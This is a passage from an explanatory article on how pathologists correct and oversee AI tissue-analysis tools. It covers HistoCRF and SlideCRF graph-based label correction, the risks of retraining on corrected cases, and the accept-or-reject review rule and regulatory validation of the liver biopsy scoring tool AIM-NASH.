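The other two sums contain *pairwise* terms, which each depend on two patches. These terms use a similarity $s_{vw}$ between the patches from another foundation model, UNI-2h.

- The diversity term links each patch to patches that look very different from it, the set $N_v$. If the two have the same label, the cost is $1 - s_{vw}$, and otherwise it is zero.
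- The annotation term links each patch that the pathologist has annotated, the set $\mathcal{A}$, to patches that look very similar, the set $M_v$. If the two have different labels, the cost is $s_{vw}$, and otherwise it is zero.

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 0.1 and 0.01. Each patch has 16 links to dissimilar patches, and each annotated patch has five links to similar patches.

Even 1,000 patches with five classes have $5^{1000}$ possible sets of labels, too many to compare. HistoCRF instead keeps a probability $Q_v(l)$ for each patch and class and updates these probabilities repeatedly. Written out with the pairwise terms, the update is

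$$Q_v(l) = \frac{1}{Z_v}\exp\Big(-\phi_v(l) - \alpha\sum_{w \in N_v}(1-s_{vw})\,Q_w(l) - \beta\sum_{w \in A_v} s_{vw}\,\big[1-Q_w(l)\big]\Big)$$

Here $A_v$ is the set of annotated patches linked to $v$, and $Z_v$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A class becomes less probable for a patch if the patch does not look like that class, if very different patches have that class, or if a similar annotated patch has another label. The software repeats the update 50 times and draws new links from the most similar and most dissimilar patches each time, so one annotation can affect many more than five patches.

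Suppose a patch has a 0.55 probability of cancer and 0.45 of benign tissue, and the pathologist annotates a very similar patch ($s = 0.9$) as benign. This example uses $\beta = 0.5$ and ignores the diversity term to make the effect visible in one round. The annotation adds a penalty of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to the cancer label, which multiplies its weight by $e^{-0.45}$, or 0.64.

| Class | Probability before | Weight after the annotation | New probability |
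|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.55 | 0.55 × 0.64 = 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Benign | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

The patch changes to benign although the pathologist never looked at it. If it had started at 0.90 for cancer, it would have dropped only to 0.85 and kept its label. An annotation therefore changes the labels of uncertain patches most easily, while a confident error may need several annotations or a direct correction.

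### The results, and who made the corrections

Godelaine and colleagues tested HistoCRF on five collections of labelled patches. Without any annotation, the diversity term raised average accuracy from 48.6% for the zero-shot predictions to 64.6%. With 100 annotations, average accuracy reached 81.2%.

The method is fast enough for interactive use. On one graphics processor, message passing took about 1.5 seconds for 1,000 patches, 2.5 seconds for 10,000 and 8 seconds for 100,000. On a slide with 10,000 patches, a pathologist who added 100 annotations in 20 steps would wait less than a minute in total.

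In the HistoCRF experiments, a program that knew the right labels stood in for the pathologist. It picked five misclassified patches, annotated them correctly, ran HistoCRF, and repeated this until it had annotated 100 patches. A real pathologist would have to find the errors first. At the final accuracy on the NCT collection, 96.9%, someone checking patches at random would look at about 160 to find five errors. Uncertainty estimates could shorten the search but would miss errors made with high confidence.

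### How much of the gain comes from spread?

Correcting 100 misclassified patches raises accuracy even if no other prediction changes, and the gain is larger in a smaller collection. BACH has 400 patches, and HistoCRF misclassified about 102 of them before annotation. Correcting 100 of those errors by hand would leave about two.

Godelaine and colleagues do not state whether the score includes the annotated patches, so the table shows the accuracy expected in each case if corrections did not spread to other patches. It assumes that the model misclassified all 100 annotated patches before annotation.

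| Collection | Patches | Before annotation | No spread, annotated patches counted | No spread, annotated patches left out | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACH (breast) | 400 | 74.4% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| BRACS (breast) | 568 | 47.2% | 64.8% | 57.3% | 69.2% |
| SICAP (prostate) | 1,500 | 61.8% | 68.5% | 66.2% | 72.1% |
| NCT (cancer and normal tissue) | About 7,000 | 72.1% | 73.5% | 73.1% | 96.9% |
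| ESCA (oesophagus) | About 100,000 | 67.4% | 67.5% | 67.5% | 68.4% |

The most impressive score, 99.6% on BACH, is almost exactly what correcting 100 patches would give without HistoCRF. The best evidence that corrections spread comes from NCT, where each one fixed about 16 other patches, or about 1,600 in total. On ESCA, each correction fixed about nine others, but the collection is so large that accuracy barely changed. On BRACS and SICAP, each correction fixed less than one other patch on average.

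If the scores include the annotated patches, correcting those patches accounts for about 10 of the 16.6 percentage points that annotation added to the average. Most of the rest comes from NCT, whose classes are broad types of cancerous and normal tissue, so patches that look alike usually belong to the same class. BRACS divides breast lesions into seven types that can resemble each other, so similar patches are less likely to share a label.

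Another experiment on BRACS suggests that the annotated patches affect the score directly. Annotating 100 misclassified patches in one step raised accuracy by 16.4 points, to 63.6%. With $\beta$ set to zero, which removes the links from annotated patches to similar ones, accuracy was 59.7%, so only 3.9 points of the gain depended on those links. The other 12.5 points could come from counting annotated patches as correct or excluding them from the score, or from the diversity term.

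On BACH, corrections do spread somewhat to other patches when the program annotates patches at random. About 26 of 100 random patches would have been wrong, and correcting only those would raise accuracy from 74.4% to about 81%. HistoCRF reached 90.2%, so about 38 other patches must have become correct.

### Comparison with label propagation

Godelaine and colleagues compared HistoCRF with *label propagation*, an older method that spreads labels from annotated patches across a graph of similar ones. Label propagation starts from the annotations alone, without the zero-shot predictions. It also has to invert a matrix with a row and a column for every patch, which took too much memory on ESCA.

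The published averages for label propagation therefore cover four collections, while those for HistoCRF cover five, including ESCA, where HistoCRF scored below its average in most tests. With 100 random annotations, they are 78.6% for label propagation and 75.5% for HistoCRF. The comparison is fairer on the four collections that both methods completed:

| Annotated patches | Random: label propagation | Random: HistoCRF | Misclassified: label propagation | Misclassified: HistoCRF |
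|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46.6% | 65.8% | 43.4% | 66.5% |
| 25 | 66.5% | 69.4% | 58.8% | 70.8% |
| 50 | 72.5% | 72.4% | 64.4% | 74.0% |
| 100 | 78.6% | 77.4% | 69.2% | 78.1% |

HistoCRF performs much better than label propagation with few annotations, but the two perform equally well with 50 random annotations, and label propagation is slightly better with 100. On NCT, label propagation reached 96.0%, compared with 86.9% for HistoCRF. When the program annotated only misclassified patches, HistoCRF stayed ahead. Such patches are often unusual examples of their class, which probably hurts label propagation because it has no other information. The table covers only annotation in one step because label propagation was not tested with repeated rounds of correction.

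In *DEPICTER* (2024), a pathologist selects a few benign and cancerous patches, and the software spreads these labels to patches with similar foundation-model descriptions. Three pathologists used it in real time, and the researchers also ran simulations on three public cancer collections. DEPICTER clusters the descriptions instead of passing messages over a graph, so the study shows that pathologists can work with this kind of tool but not how well they would correct a graph model.

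### Corrections on whole slides

Godelaine, Zanella and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Slide Image Analysis under Realistic Few-Shot Annotation Protocols*, criticised the conditions of the first test. Its collections pooled patches from many slides, so a patch had no real neighbours. Most classes had similar numbers of patches, whereas a single slide may contain only a few of the tissue types. The annotated patches could lie anywhere, but a pathologist usually marks a few connected areas.

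The new version, SlideCRF, also links neighbouring patches and patches with similar texture and colour. It adds a penalty for any class that the pathologist has not annotated, since that class may be absent from the slide. Each simulated click labels five adjacent patches, and clicks are counted per class present on the slide. The table gives macro F1 out of 100.

| Whole slides | Zero-shot | HistoCRF, 1 click | HistoCRF, 16 clicks | SlideCRF, 1 click | SlideCRF, 16 clicks |
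|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACH (10 breast slides) | 43.7 | 44.7 | 51.6 | 60.6 | 73.8 |
| CATCH (70 dog skin slides) | 36.9 | 46.5 | 56.6 | 64.3 | 70.6 |
| SKINCANCER (290 human skin slides) | 9.0 | 48.0 | 67.6 | 57.6 | 79.6 |
| TIGER (93 breast slides) | 69.1 | 67.0 | 67.9 | 73.0 | 84.7 |

HistoCRF looks much weaker here. On BACH it gained only one point from one click per class, and on TIGER its macro F1 ended slightly below that of the zero-shot predictions, even though every annotation was correct. A likely cause is its diversity term, which encourages different labels. This helps when all classes are present but produces false labels on slides with few classes. On CATCH, a version of the model that applied the term throughout predicted about 13 classes per slide, although slides contained fewer than four on average.

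SlideCRF provides better evidence that a correction can fix other errors. On CATCH, macro F1 rose from 36.9 to 64.3 with one click per class, even though those clicks cover fewer than 20 patches on average and the slides have at least 4,200. Part of that rise comes from the model learning which classes are present, and part from terms that do not use the annotations. Among the terms that SlideCRF added, the links between neighbours helped most. But like other forms of smoothing, they make an isolated deposit of tumour easier to miss.

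With 16 clicks per class, correcting errors in rounds also gave a macro F1 about 6 points higher than placing all the corrections at once. After each round, the program could target the remaining errors. Placing all the corrections at once did worse on average than marking typical areas of each tissue. This suggests that pathologists should start with clear examples and then correct what remains. Godelaine and colleagues leave tests with pathologists to future work, so it is unclear whether pathologists would place clicks as the program did.

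### How a mistaken correction spreads

HistoCRF cannot tell a right annotation from a wrong one. In the worked example, the uncertain patch changed from cancer to benign because a similar patch carried a benign annotation. If the pathologist had mislabelled the annotated patch, the same calculation would have turned a correct cancer label into a missed cancer. On a collection like NCT, where each correct annotation fixed about 16 other patches, a wrong one might cause errors in a similar number. This is a rough guess, because neither HistoCRF nor SlideCRF has been tested with wrong annotations.

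A correct annotation can also cause errors. With 100 annotations in one step, HistoCRF did worse when the program chose misclassified patches than when it chose random ones, on both BACH (87.2% against 90.2%) and SICAP (66.4% against 68.9%). A misclassified patch may look like tissue of another class, so spreading its correct label to similar patches can mislabel them. Random patches also represent the slide more evenly, which may explain part of the difference.

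A pathologist's omissions can also spread, because SlideCRF treats a class that the pathologist has not annotated as less likely everywhere on the slide. Godelaine and colleagues tested this on CATCH by leaving one of the rarer classes without annotations. The model then kept only 17–24% of its recall for that class (the share of the class's patches that it finds). With a stronger penalty, recall fell to 5% or less. Overall macro F1 stayed high at the standard setting, so an average score could hide the loss of a small tumour that the pathologist had overlooked. This is particularly dangerous for oversight because the model becomes less likely to flag what the pathologist missed.

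Some systems also apply a correction to other images. *Explainable Human-in-the-Loop Segmentation via Critic Feedback Signals* (2025), which is not specific to pathology, describes software that stores the colour and texture of each corrected region. When the software finds a similar region in another image, it applies the same correction automatically. This saves work, but a wrong correction could affect patients whose images the reviewer never opened.

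Limiting how far a correction spreads reduces this risk. *IMVS* (2026) describes a tool for radiology scans that, in its automatic mode, passes an accepted outline from one slice to the next for at most 17 slices. The limit is a compromise between letting errors grow and making the user step in more often. Developers could similarly limit how many patches in a tissue graph one annotation can change.

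It would also help to show the pathologist every patch whose label changed after a correction, with an option to undo the correction. The pathologist could then judge directly how the correction spread, instead of comparing two coloured maps from memory. HistoCRF and SlideCRF select some of their links at random, so the software would need to save those links to reproduce the result.

### Retraining on corrected cases

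Corrections in HistoCRF apply only to the current set of patches, so the same kind of error can return on the next slide. Sporring (2026), in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations*, warns that improving the current image does not show that a model has learned anything for later ones. Even updating the model's weights may help with only one image, as in a method that adapts a network to each scan separately.

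In *Towards Human-AI Collaboration System for the Detection of Invasive Ductal Carcinoma*, Han, Eldaly and Oyelere (2025) tried to make corrections last. Their model is a CNN, not a graph model, and classifies small patches of breast tissue by whether they contain invasive cancer. It misclassified 458 of 7,218 test images (93.65% accuracy), and 351 of those errors were missed cancers.

The researchers added 40 misclassified patches, 20 for each kind of error, to the training set with the correct labels and retrained the model. They repeated the experiment with three other groups of 40. The retrained models correctly classified 28, 34, 31 and 30 of the 40 patches in each group, or 70–85%. Accuracy in each group started at 0% because the researchers chose only misclassified patches.

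The meaning of these results depends on which patches were used to test the retrained model. The paper's text describes a test on the same 40 patches that had just been added to the training set. If so, the improvement mostly shows that the network could memorise them, and it still got about a quarter wrong. A diagram in the same paper instead mentions 40 new samples. Success on new errors would be better evidence of learning, but it would still need to be compared with the results of a model retrained without the corrections, because retraining alone can change the result for borderline patches.

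Han and colleagues attribute the best group's result to better patch selection, but with 40 patches per group, the difference between 28 and 34 could easily be due to chance. The correct labels came with the dataset, so the experiment also does not test how good a pathologist's corrections are.

The original 93.65% may also be too high. The researchers made rotated and shifted copies of the patches before dividing the images into training and test sets, so copies of the same patch could appear in both.

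More importantly, Han and colleagues do not report accuracy on the full test set after retraining. A neural network uses the same weights for every image, so a change that fixes one kind of patch can spoil another. Researchers call it *catastrophic forgetting* when a network loses much of what it had learned, but even a small loss can matter. The original model classified 6,760 test images correctly, and if retraining had spoiled just 0.5% of them, the 34 new errors would have cancelled the roughly 31 corrections in an average group.

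Han and colleagues reduced this risk by training on the old images together with the corrected ones. *IMVS* is designed to learn from corrections "without forgetting" the original training data, and it changes only one small network while keeping another fixed. Developers of a graph model could retrain the nucleus detector, the GNN or both. A GNN that has adapted to an old detector's errors may do worse with a better detector, so developers need to test the complete model with any new detector.

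Evidence from other image tools suggests that corrections can save work, but it comes from very few users. Sporring describes a test in which one annotator used Cellpose 2.0, a tool that outlines cells. When the annotator corrected the outlines and retrained the model between images, they had to draw 167 cells by hand in one category and 158 in another. Without this loop, they had to draw 663 and 897. Part of the reduction came from starting with a pre-trained model. In a cell graph, a better detector of this kind would mean fewer missing or false nodes on every later slide.

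It is less clear that correcting errors teaches a model more than ordinary annotation does. Sporring also reviews a study of RootPainter, a tool that learns from corrections to its outlines. In the study, two of the tool's developers spent equal time on correction and on full annotation. Measurements from the resulting models matched the reference with an $R^2$ of 0.80 after correction and 0.75 after full annotation ($R^2$ is 1 for a perfect match), but the difference was not statistically significant.

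Corrected cases are a biased sample because they contain only errors that someone noticed. If pathologists often spot false alarms but rarely see the cancers that the model misses, retraining on their corrections could make the model less likely to call cancer. Developers can guard against this by adding randomly selected cases to the corrected ones. To detect whether the retrained model now fails on cases it used to get right, they need to compare the old and new versions case by case on a separate test set that is never used for training.

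## How does accept-or-reject review work in the liver biopsy tool AIM-NASH?

CLARUS and HistoCRF let a user change a graph or its labels and then recalculate the result. With AIM-NASH, a pathologist can only accept or reject the finished scores, and has to disagree by at least two points before a score can change. Two regulators have examined the tool, so there is an unusually detailed record of how this kind of oversight works.

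AIM-NASH measures the severity of MASH (metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis), a form of fatty liver disease that can lead to cirrhosis, liver cancer or a transplant. The disease used to be called NASH, and some publications call the tool AIM-MASH. The Boston company PathAI developed the tool for drug trials, in which pathologists score liver biopsies to decide who can take part and whether the treatment worked.

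The European Medicines Agency (EMA) qualified AIM-NASH in February 2025, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) followed in December. Both decisions apply to trials of MASH drugs, not to routine diagnosis. In *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool*, Pulaski, Harrison and colleagues (2025) note that a diagnostic version could need more training or testing, because patients in ordinary care may differ from those in trials.

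### What one point can decide

Pathologists in MASH trials score four features on two slides, one with the usual pink and blue stain and one with a trichrome stain, which highlights scar tissue.

| Feature | What it is | Scale | Slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | Fat in liver cells | 0–3 | Pink and blue |
| Lobular inflammation | Clusters of immune cells among the liver cells | 0–3 | Pink and blue |
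| Ballooning | Swollen, damaged liver cells | 0–2 | Pink and blue |
| Fibrosis | Scarring | 0–4 | Trichrome |

The first three scores add up to an activity score between 0 and 8. Trials commonly admit patients with a total of at least 4 and at least one point for each feature. A trial may then count the disease as resolved if ballooning has fallen to 0 and inflammation is 0 or 1. Trials also commonly count a one-stage improvement in fibrosis as a success. A single point can therefore determine whether a patient enters a trial or counts as a success.

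Pathologists often give the same slide different scores. According to EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025), pairs of pathologists gave the same score on 70% of slides for steatosis, 62% for fibrosis, 56% for ballooning and 45% for inflammation. Some trials use a panel of three pathologists to reduce this variation. EMA expects AIM-NASH and one reviewing pathologist to replace the panel.

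### From tissue to score

AIM-NASH works in two stages. First, CNNs label every pixel of the slide. One finds artefacts such as folds and blur so the software can exclude them, and others mark fat, inflammation, ballooned cells and scar tissue. EMA reports that 76 pathologists made 116,346 annotations to train the CNNs.

Iyer, Juyal and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* that the software next groups the labelled pixels into clusters and builds a graph from them. GNNs then predict a score for each feature from how the clusters are arranged in the tissue. This suits fibrosis, because its stage depends on the pattern of scarring as well as the amount.

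Ten liver pathologists provided the scores that trained the GNNs. Because pathologists have different habits, the model learns a separate adjustment for each one. For slide $i$ and pathologist $j$, the predicted score is

$$\hat{s}_{ij} = f(G_i) + b_j$$

where $f(G_i)$ is the part that depends on the graph and $b_j$ is the pathologist's bias. Suppose one pathologist tends to score ballooning 0.4 points lower than the others. The model can learn a bias of −0.4 for that pathologist instead of learning that the tissue is healthier than it is. On new slides, the software drops $b_j$ and reports only the part from the graph.

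This removes differences between the ten pathologists, but not a habit that they all share.

The GNNs calculate scores on a continuous scale, and the software then converts them to grades. For steatosis, Iyer and colleagues give the ranges as 0 to 1 for grade 0, 1 to 2 for grade 1, and so on. A slide that scores 1.95 therefore gets the same grade as one that scores 1.05, but a lower grade than one that scores 2.05.

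### The one-point rule

EMA describes a review with these steps:

1. The pathologist checks that the tissue, stain and scan are good enough and looks for signs of other diseases. If the quality is poor, the pathologist can ask for a new stain or scan.
2. The pathologist reviews the tool's four scores, with or without the overlays.
3. If the pathologist agrees with a score or differs by only one point, the pathologist accepts it.
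4. If the pathologist differs by two points or more, the pathologist rejects the score and a second pathologist reviews the case.
5. If the two pathologists cannot agree, the first pathologist's score is final.

Pulaski and colleagues describe a slightly different final step, in which the two pathologists hold a call and agree on a score. The EMA leaves the details of what happens after a rejection to each trial's protocol.

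The third step limits the pathologist most. In *Analytical and Clinical Validation of AIM-NASH*, an earlier version of the validation paper, Pulaski, Harrison and colleagues state that pathologists could change a score only if their own differed from the tool's by at least two points, though they could record smaller disagreements. The aim is to stop one pathologist's habits from influencing the trial. If reviewers could change every score by a point, much of the variation that the tool is meant to remove would return.

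The scales are so short that few scores would count as a rejection under the rule. This table shows which scores a pathologist would have to give to reject the tool's.

| Tool's score | Steatosis or inflammation | Ballooning | Fibrosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 or 3 | 2 | 2, 3 or 4 |
| 1 | 3 | None | 3 or 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 4 |
| 3 | 0 or 1 | – | 0 or 1 |
| 4 | – | – | 0, 1 or 2 |

A pathologist cannot reject a ballooning score of 1 as wrong, because no score on that scale is two points away from it. The pathologist can still reject the slide for poor quality. In one of the tests that EMA reports, the tool gave 58 of 145 slides (40%) a ballooning score of 1.

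Now consider a patient whose biopsy lies near the entry limit.

| | Steatosis | Inflammation | Ballooning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologist | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AIM-NASH | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The pathologist's total of 3 would keep this patient out of the trial. The tool's total of 4, with at least one point for each feature, meets the entry requirement. The two differ by only one point for inflammation, which is too little to reject the tool's score, so the patient qualifies. Small differences can also add up. If the tool had given 2 for every feature, its total would be 6, twice the pathologist's, but the pathologist still couldn't reject any of the scores because each would differ by only one point.

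The same thing can happen at the end of a trial. If the pathologist sees no ballooned cells and the tool scores ballooning as 1, the patient does not count as resolved.

The tool may be right in such cases, since pathologists often disagree about inflammation and ballooning. But the FDA (2025) announcement states that "pathologists are fully responsible for final interpretation", and if a trial applies the one-point rule, a pathologist can be responsible for a score that they disagree with and cannot change.

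### The concern about mixed readings

EMA was concerned that the tool would in effect score most slides in a trial, while two pathologists scored the rejected ones. The trial would then combine two ways of measuring. This matters most if rejections are more common in one treatment group, for example because a drug changes the tissue in a way that was not represented in the tool's training data. Pulaski and colleagues acknowledge that drugs that work in new ways could be difficult for the current model.

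Suppose 100 patients receive a drug and 100 receive a placebo. The tool alone counts 30 successes with the drug and 20 with the placebo. Reviewers reject the tool's scores for eight patients on the drug and one on the placebo. The pathologists' scores change six of those eight from failures to successes and leave the placebo total at 20, so the drug's advantage grows from 10 to 16 percentage points.

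The EMA therefore advises drug companies to plan a sensitivity analysis, which repeats a calculation under different assumptions to see whether the conclusion changes. In this case, the company calculates the drug's effect once using only the tool's scores and again with pathologists' scores replacing the rejected ones. In the example, the two results would be 10 and 16 points.

The choice of scorer can change a trial's result substantially. In Iyer and colleagues' reanalysis of the ATLAS trial, 24% of patients on a drug combination had resolved disease without worse fibrosis according to AIM-NASH, compared with 5% according to the trial's pathologist. EMA also describes a trial of pegbelfermin in which the difference from placebo was statistically significant with AIM-NASH but not with manual scoring. In other trials, the effects were smaller with AIM-NASH than with manual scoring, so EMA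 saw no sign that the tool consistently favours drugs. All the reanalyses EMA considered used the tool without a reviewer.

The analysis EMA advises covers only rejected slides, whose number EMA describes as negligible so far. With so few rejections, the two calculations will give almost the same answer, however often reviewers disagreed by one point. Companies could test the effect of those disagreements by repeating the analysis with the reviewers' own scores, but EMA does not ask for this.

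### How accurate is the tool without a reviewer?

PathAI first tested AIM-NASH alone on 607 biopsy samples from three completed trials. The reference standard came from two panels of liver pathologists. In each panel, two pathologists scored the slides and a third settled disagreements. Other pathologists scored the same slides by hand, each working alone.

The results are weighted kappas with *linear* weights, $w_{ij} = |i-j|$, so they are not comparable with the quadratic kappas for prostate grading.

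| Feature | AIM-NASH alone | Manual reads | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.679 | 0.724 | −0.045 (−0.095 to 0.006) |
| Inflammation | 0.412 | 0.402 | 0.010 (−0.063 to 0.104) |
| Ballooning | 0.597 | 0.430 | 0.168 (0.098 to 0.252) |
| Fibrosis | 0.654 | 0.630 | 0.024 (−0.023 to 0.088) |

The tool was clearly better than individual pathologists at scoring ballooning. For the other features, the aim was to show that it was *non-inferior*, meaning not worse by more than a preset margin of 0.1. The lower end of the confidence interval for the difference therefore had to stay above −0.1, and steatosis only just passed, at −0.095. In one of the three trials, the tool's kappa for steatosis was 0.104 lower than that of the manual reads, but the study was too small to draw firm conclusions about single trials.

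The tool gives the same score every time it analyses the same image, but a new scan of the same slide can change the result. When one laboratory scanned about 150 slides on three different days, the tool's scores agreed on 93% to 96% of slides, depending on the feature. Agreement was lower between laboratories.

| Feature | Same slide, three laboratories | Pairs of pathologists |
|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 85.6% | 70.3% |
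| Inflammation | 84.7% | 45.3% |
| Ballooning | 91.2% | 55.6% |
| Fibrosis | 86.8% | 61.5% |

AIM-NASH was much more consistent than pathologists were with each other. However, only its ballooning scores met the goal of agreement above 85% with statistical confidence. About one in eight fibrosis comparisons gave different stages, even though the tissue, stain and scanner model were the same. If most of these differences are a single stage, the one-point rule would leave them uncorrected, although one stage is enough to count as an improvement in a trial. The EMA recommends that trials standardise staining and scanning as far as possible.

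### What the overlays show, and what they leave out

AIM-NASH can display coloured overlays of the fat, inflammation, ballooned cells and scar tissue that its CNNs detect. For each feature, PathAI tested the overlays on 160 squares of tissue, each 500 micrometres wide. Three liver pathologists judged whether the overlay missed too much of the feature or marked too much.

For every feature, the lower end of the confidence interval had to be above 85%. Ballooning failed the test for missed findings because its lower end was 83.3%, although the overlays were adequate in 87% of squares. All the other results passed.

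One pathologist accounts for most of the shortfall. Two of the three judged that the overlay had found enough ballooned cells in 96% and 94% of squares, but the third judged so in only 72%. The third pathologist also saw ballooning in more squares than the others did. Of the 118 squares where at least one pathologist saw ballooning, all three saw it in only 65. EMA concluded that the study had formally failed, but it accepted that disagreement about ballooning explained the result and that a pathologist would also be looking at the slide.

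The way the study selected squares may make the overlays look better than they are. Software proposed squares using the tool's own findings as a rough guide, and a pathologist then chose among them without seeing the overlays. Areas where the CNNs had missed a feature completely may therefore have been less likely to be included.

The limit for marking too much was also generous, since an overlay passed if it overestimated a feature by no more than 20% of the square's area. That is reasonable for fat or scar tissue, which can cover large areas. But if a ballooned cell is about 40 micrometres across, 20% of the square equals the area of about 40 such cells, and a few are enough to affect the score. PathAI itself listed measuring ballooning and inflammation by area as a limitation, because pathologists normally count them.

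In a later study, reviewers rated the overlays useful or very useful about 35% of the time for steatosis and fibrosis, 38% for inflammation and 44% for ballooning. Most of the other ratings were neutral.

Even a perfect overlay would show only what the CNNs found. EMA describes no display of the graph's nodes, its edges or their influence on the score, so a reviewer can see the GNN's input and output but not how it computes the score.

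For example, an overlay might correctly mark all the scar tissue on a slide while the GNN gives fibrosis stage 3 instead of 2. A pathologist can notice this error by staging the slide independently, but the overlay won't show what caused it. If the overlay itself is wrong, EMA's workflow has no step for the pathologist to correct it and have the GNN recalculate the score.

The review that EMA describes uses only whole grades, but reviewers would also benefit from knowing how close a score was to the boundary between two grades. A reviewer who thinks a slide is grade 1 has more reason to object to a score of 2 if the underlying value was 2.05 than if it was 2.9.

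### Did reviewers catch errors?

PathAI's main study tested the complete workflow on 1,501 biopsies from three completed trials. Six liver pathologists reviewed the tool's scores, and each biopsy received one final AI-assisted score for each feature. Eight other pathologists scored biopsies by hand, with at least three reads for each biopsy. Panels again provided the reference standard. PathAI funded the study and employed many of the researchers.

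The EMA reports results for AI-assisted reads, manual reads and, in a separate analysis, the tool alone. Together, these results show how much the reviewers contributed.

| Feature | Manual reads | AIM-NASH alone | AI-assisted reads | Change with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.674 | 0.675 | 0.677 | +0.002 |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.416 | 0.419 | +0.003 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.562 | 0.563 | +0.001 |
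| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.636 | 0.653 | +0.017 |

AI-assisted reads were clearly better than manual reads for inflammation and ballooning and about equal for steatosis and fibrosis. Nearly all of the improvement came from the tool rather than from the pathologists' review, which changed the kappa by 0.003 or less for three of the four features.

Fibrosis is the only feature for which reviewers may have corrected a noticeable number of errors. It had the most two-point disagreements, about 26 cases. But the AI-assisted analysis contained 23 fewer fibrosis slides than the analysis of the tool alone. Leaving out slides that reviewers could not score might raise the kappa even if no score changed. The confidence intervals overlap, so the gain in kappa could also be due to chance.

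The one-point rule explains most of this pattern. Depending on the feature, reviewers agreed exactly with the tool in roughly 76% to 85% of cases, differed by one point in 15% to 22%, and differed by two points in 0.27% to 1.83%. Under that rule, the tool's score stood in at least 98% of cases, so review could have improved accuracy very little.

By suppressing one-point corrections, the rule made the results worse if the reviewers were usually right in those cases, and protected the results if the tool was usually right. The researchers could have checked this by comparing the reviewers' recorded disagreements with the panel's scores, but EMA's opinion contains no such comparison.

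Reviewers also let many apparent errors pass without recording disagreement. According to EMA, AIM-NASH agreed with the panel on fibrosis stage in 63.5% of cases, so the stage differed in about 36%. Even if every recorded disagreement concerned one of those cases, at least 12% of all biopsies had a stage that differed from the panel's without a reviewer objecting. Some of these differences may be the panel's mistakes, and others may reflect automation bias, since the reviewers could see the tool's scores.

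EMA also reports how closely reviewers agreed with each other when several of them assessed the same slides. The kappas were between 0.906 and 1 with AIM-NASH, compared with −0.047 to 0.735 for manual reads. The rule for accepting scores largely guarantees this high agreement. Suppose the tool gives inflammation a 2, one reviewer thinks it is 1 and another thinks it is 3. Both have to accept the 2, so the study records perfect agreement even though their own scores are two points apart. The high kappas show that the workflow produces consistent scores, which is valuable in a trial, but they are weak evidence that the reviewers came to the same judgement.

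The tool's advantage over single pathologists extends to the decisions that matter in trials. AI-assisted reads agreed with the panel more than manual reads did, both on the common entry requirement (kappa 0.632 against 0.512) and on resolution of the disease (0.532 against 0.370). In cases like the earlier example of a patient with a disputed total of 3 or 4, accepting the tool's score is therefore better on average, though it will be wrong for some patients.

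The results for fibrosis are more mixed. Compared with manual reads, AIM-NASH correctly identified a larger share of patients in stages 2 and 3 (by 9.3 percentage points) but correctly excluded a smaller share of the others (by 8.6 points). A trial that used the tool would admit more suitable patients and also more unsuitable ones. Reviewers could do little about this, because stages 1 and 2 differ by only one point on the fibrosis scale, as do stages 3 and 4.

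AI-assisted reads are worth comparing with a panel as well as with single pathologists, since EMA expects the tool and one reviewer to replace a panel. Pulaski and colleagues compared AI-assisted reads with one panel's scores, then checked how well a second panel, made up of the manual readers, agreed with the first.

| Feature | AI-assisted reads and first panel | Second panel and first panel |
|---|---|---|
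| Steatosis | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Inflammation | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Ballooning | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Fibrosis | 0.65 | 0.72 |

The AI-assisted reads stayed within the margin of 0.1 for every feature, so they were non-inferior by the study's definition. For steatosis and fibrosis, however, a second panel agreed with the first more closely than the AI-assisted reads did. Replacing a panel with AI-assisted reads would save pathologists' time and make scores more consistent, but it might make the scores for those two features less accurate.

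Reviewers may prevent errors that these figures do not measure. They can reject a poor slide or recognise another liver disease, neither of which depends on the one-point rule. PathAI acknowledges that its models had not been exposed to tissue from other organs, biopsies broken into many fragments or some kinds of artefact. EMA considered these gaps fairly unimportant because a qualified pathologist always takes part. That is plausible, but the study did not plant such problems among the slides to see whether reviewers noticed them. Because the slides came from completed trials, reviewers also could not order a new stain or scan.

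### Monitoring after qualification

The qualification applies to a *locked* version of AIM-NASH, which does not learn from new cases or rejected scores.

PathAI plans to monitor the tool in trials and track how often reviewers disagree with it by one point and by two. The company will also watch for changes in the patients and collect more cases with grades that were rare in the earlier data. In the main study, fewer than 1% of biopsies had no fibrosis, and fewer than 1% had no inflammation. EMA will receive the monitoring reports in companies' applications to market drugs tested with the tool.

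Two-point disagreements are too rare to give an early warning. At the rates in the main study, a trial with 200 biopsies would have zero to four of them for each feature, so even a doubling could be due to chance. One-point disagreements are common enough to reveal a change much sooner. But neither rate includes errors that reviewers miss, so the most useful part of the plan is comparing the scores for a sample of cases with those from a panel of pathologists.

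PathAI classifies software changes as minor or major and will revalidate major ones. EMA was concerned that small changes might add up. PathAI replied in part that the pathologist's involvement would help to evaluate changes, but the main study suggests that reviewers would miss many small shifts in the scores. EMA has no procedure for updating a qualification, so drug companies must document every change to the tool in their applications, and major changes may require a new qualification.

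EMA also warns in its opinion that a model's performance can decline as scanners, laboratory procedures or patients change, even if the software stays the same. It advises PathAI to set a performance threshold below which it would retrain the model. It also recommends that any further validation include pathologists from other countries, because all the validation data came from the US.

### Use in 2026

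The FDA's decision allows companies to use AIM-NASH in any programme to develop a MASH drug, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA backs first AI tool for use in trials, targeting MASH*. It is unclear how many trials have used it in 2026. A trial that follows the qualified workflow could provide evidence that the completed trials could not, such as how often reviewers ask for a new scan and whether they reject more scores in one treatment group.

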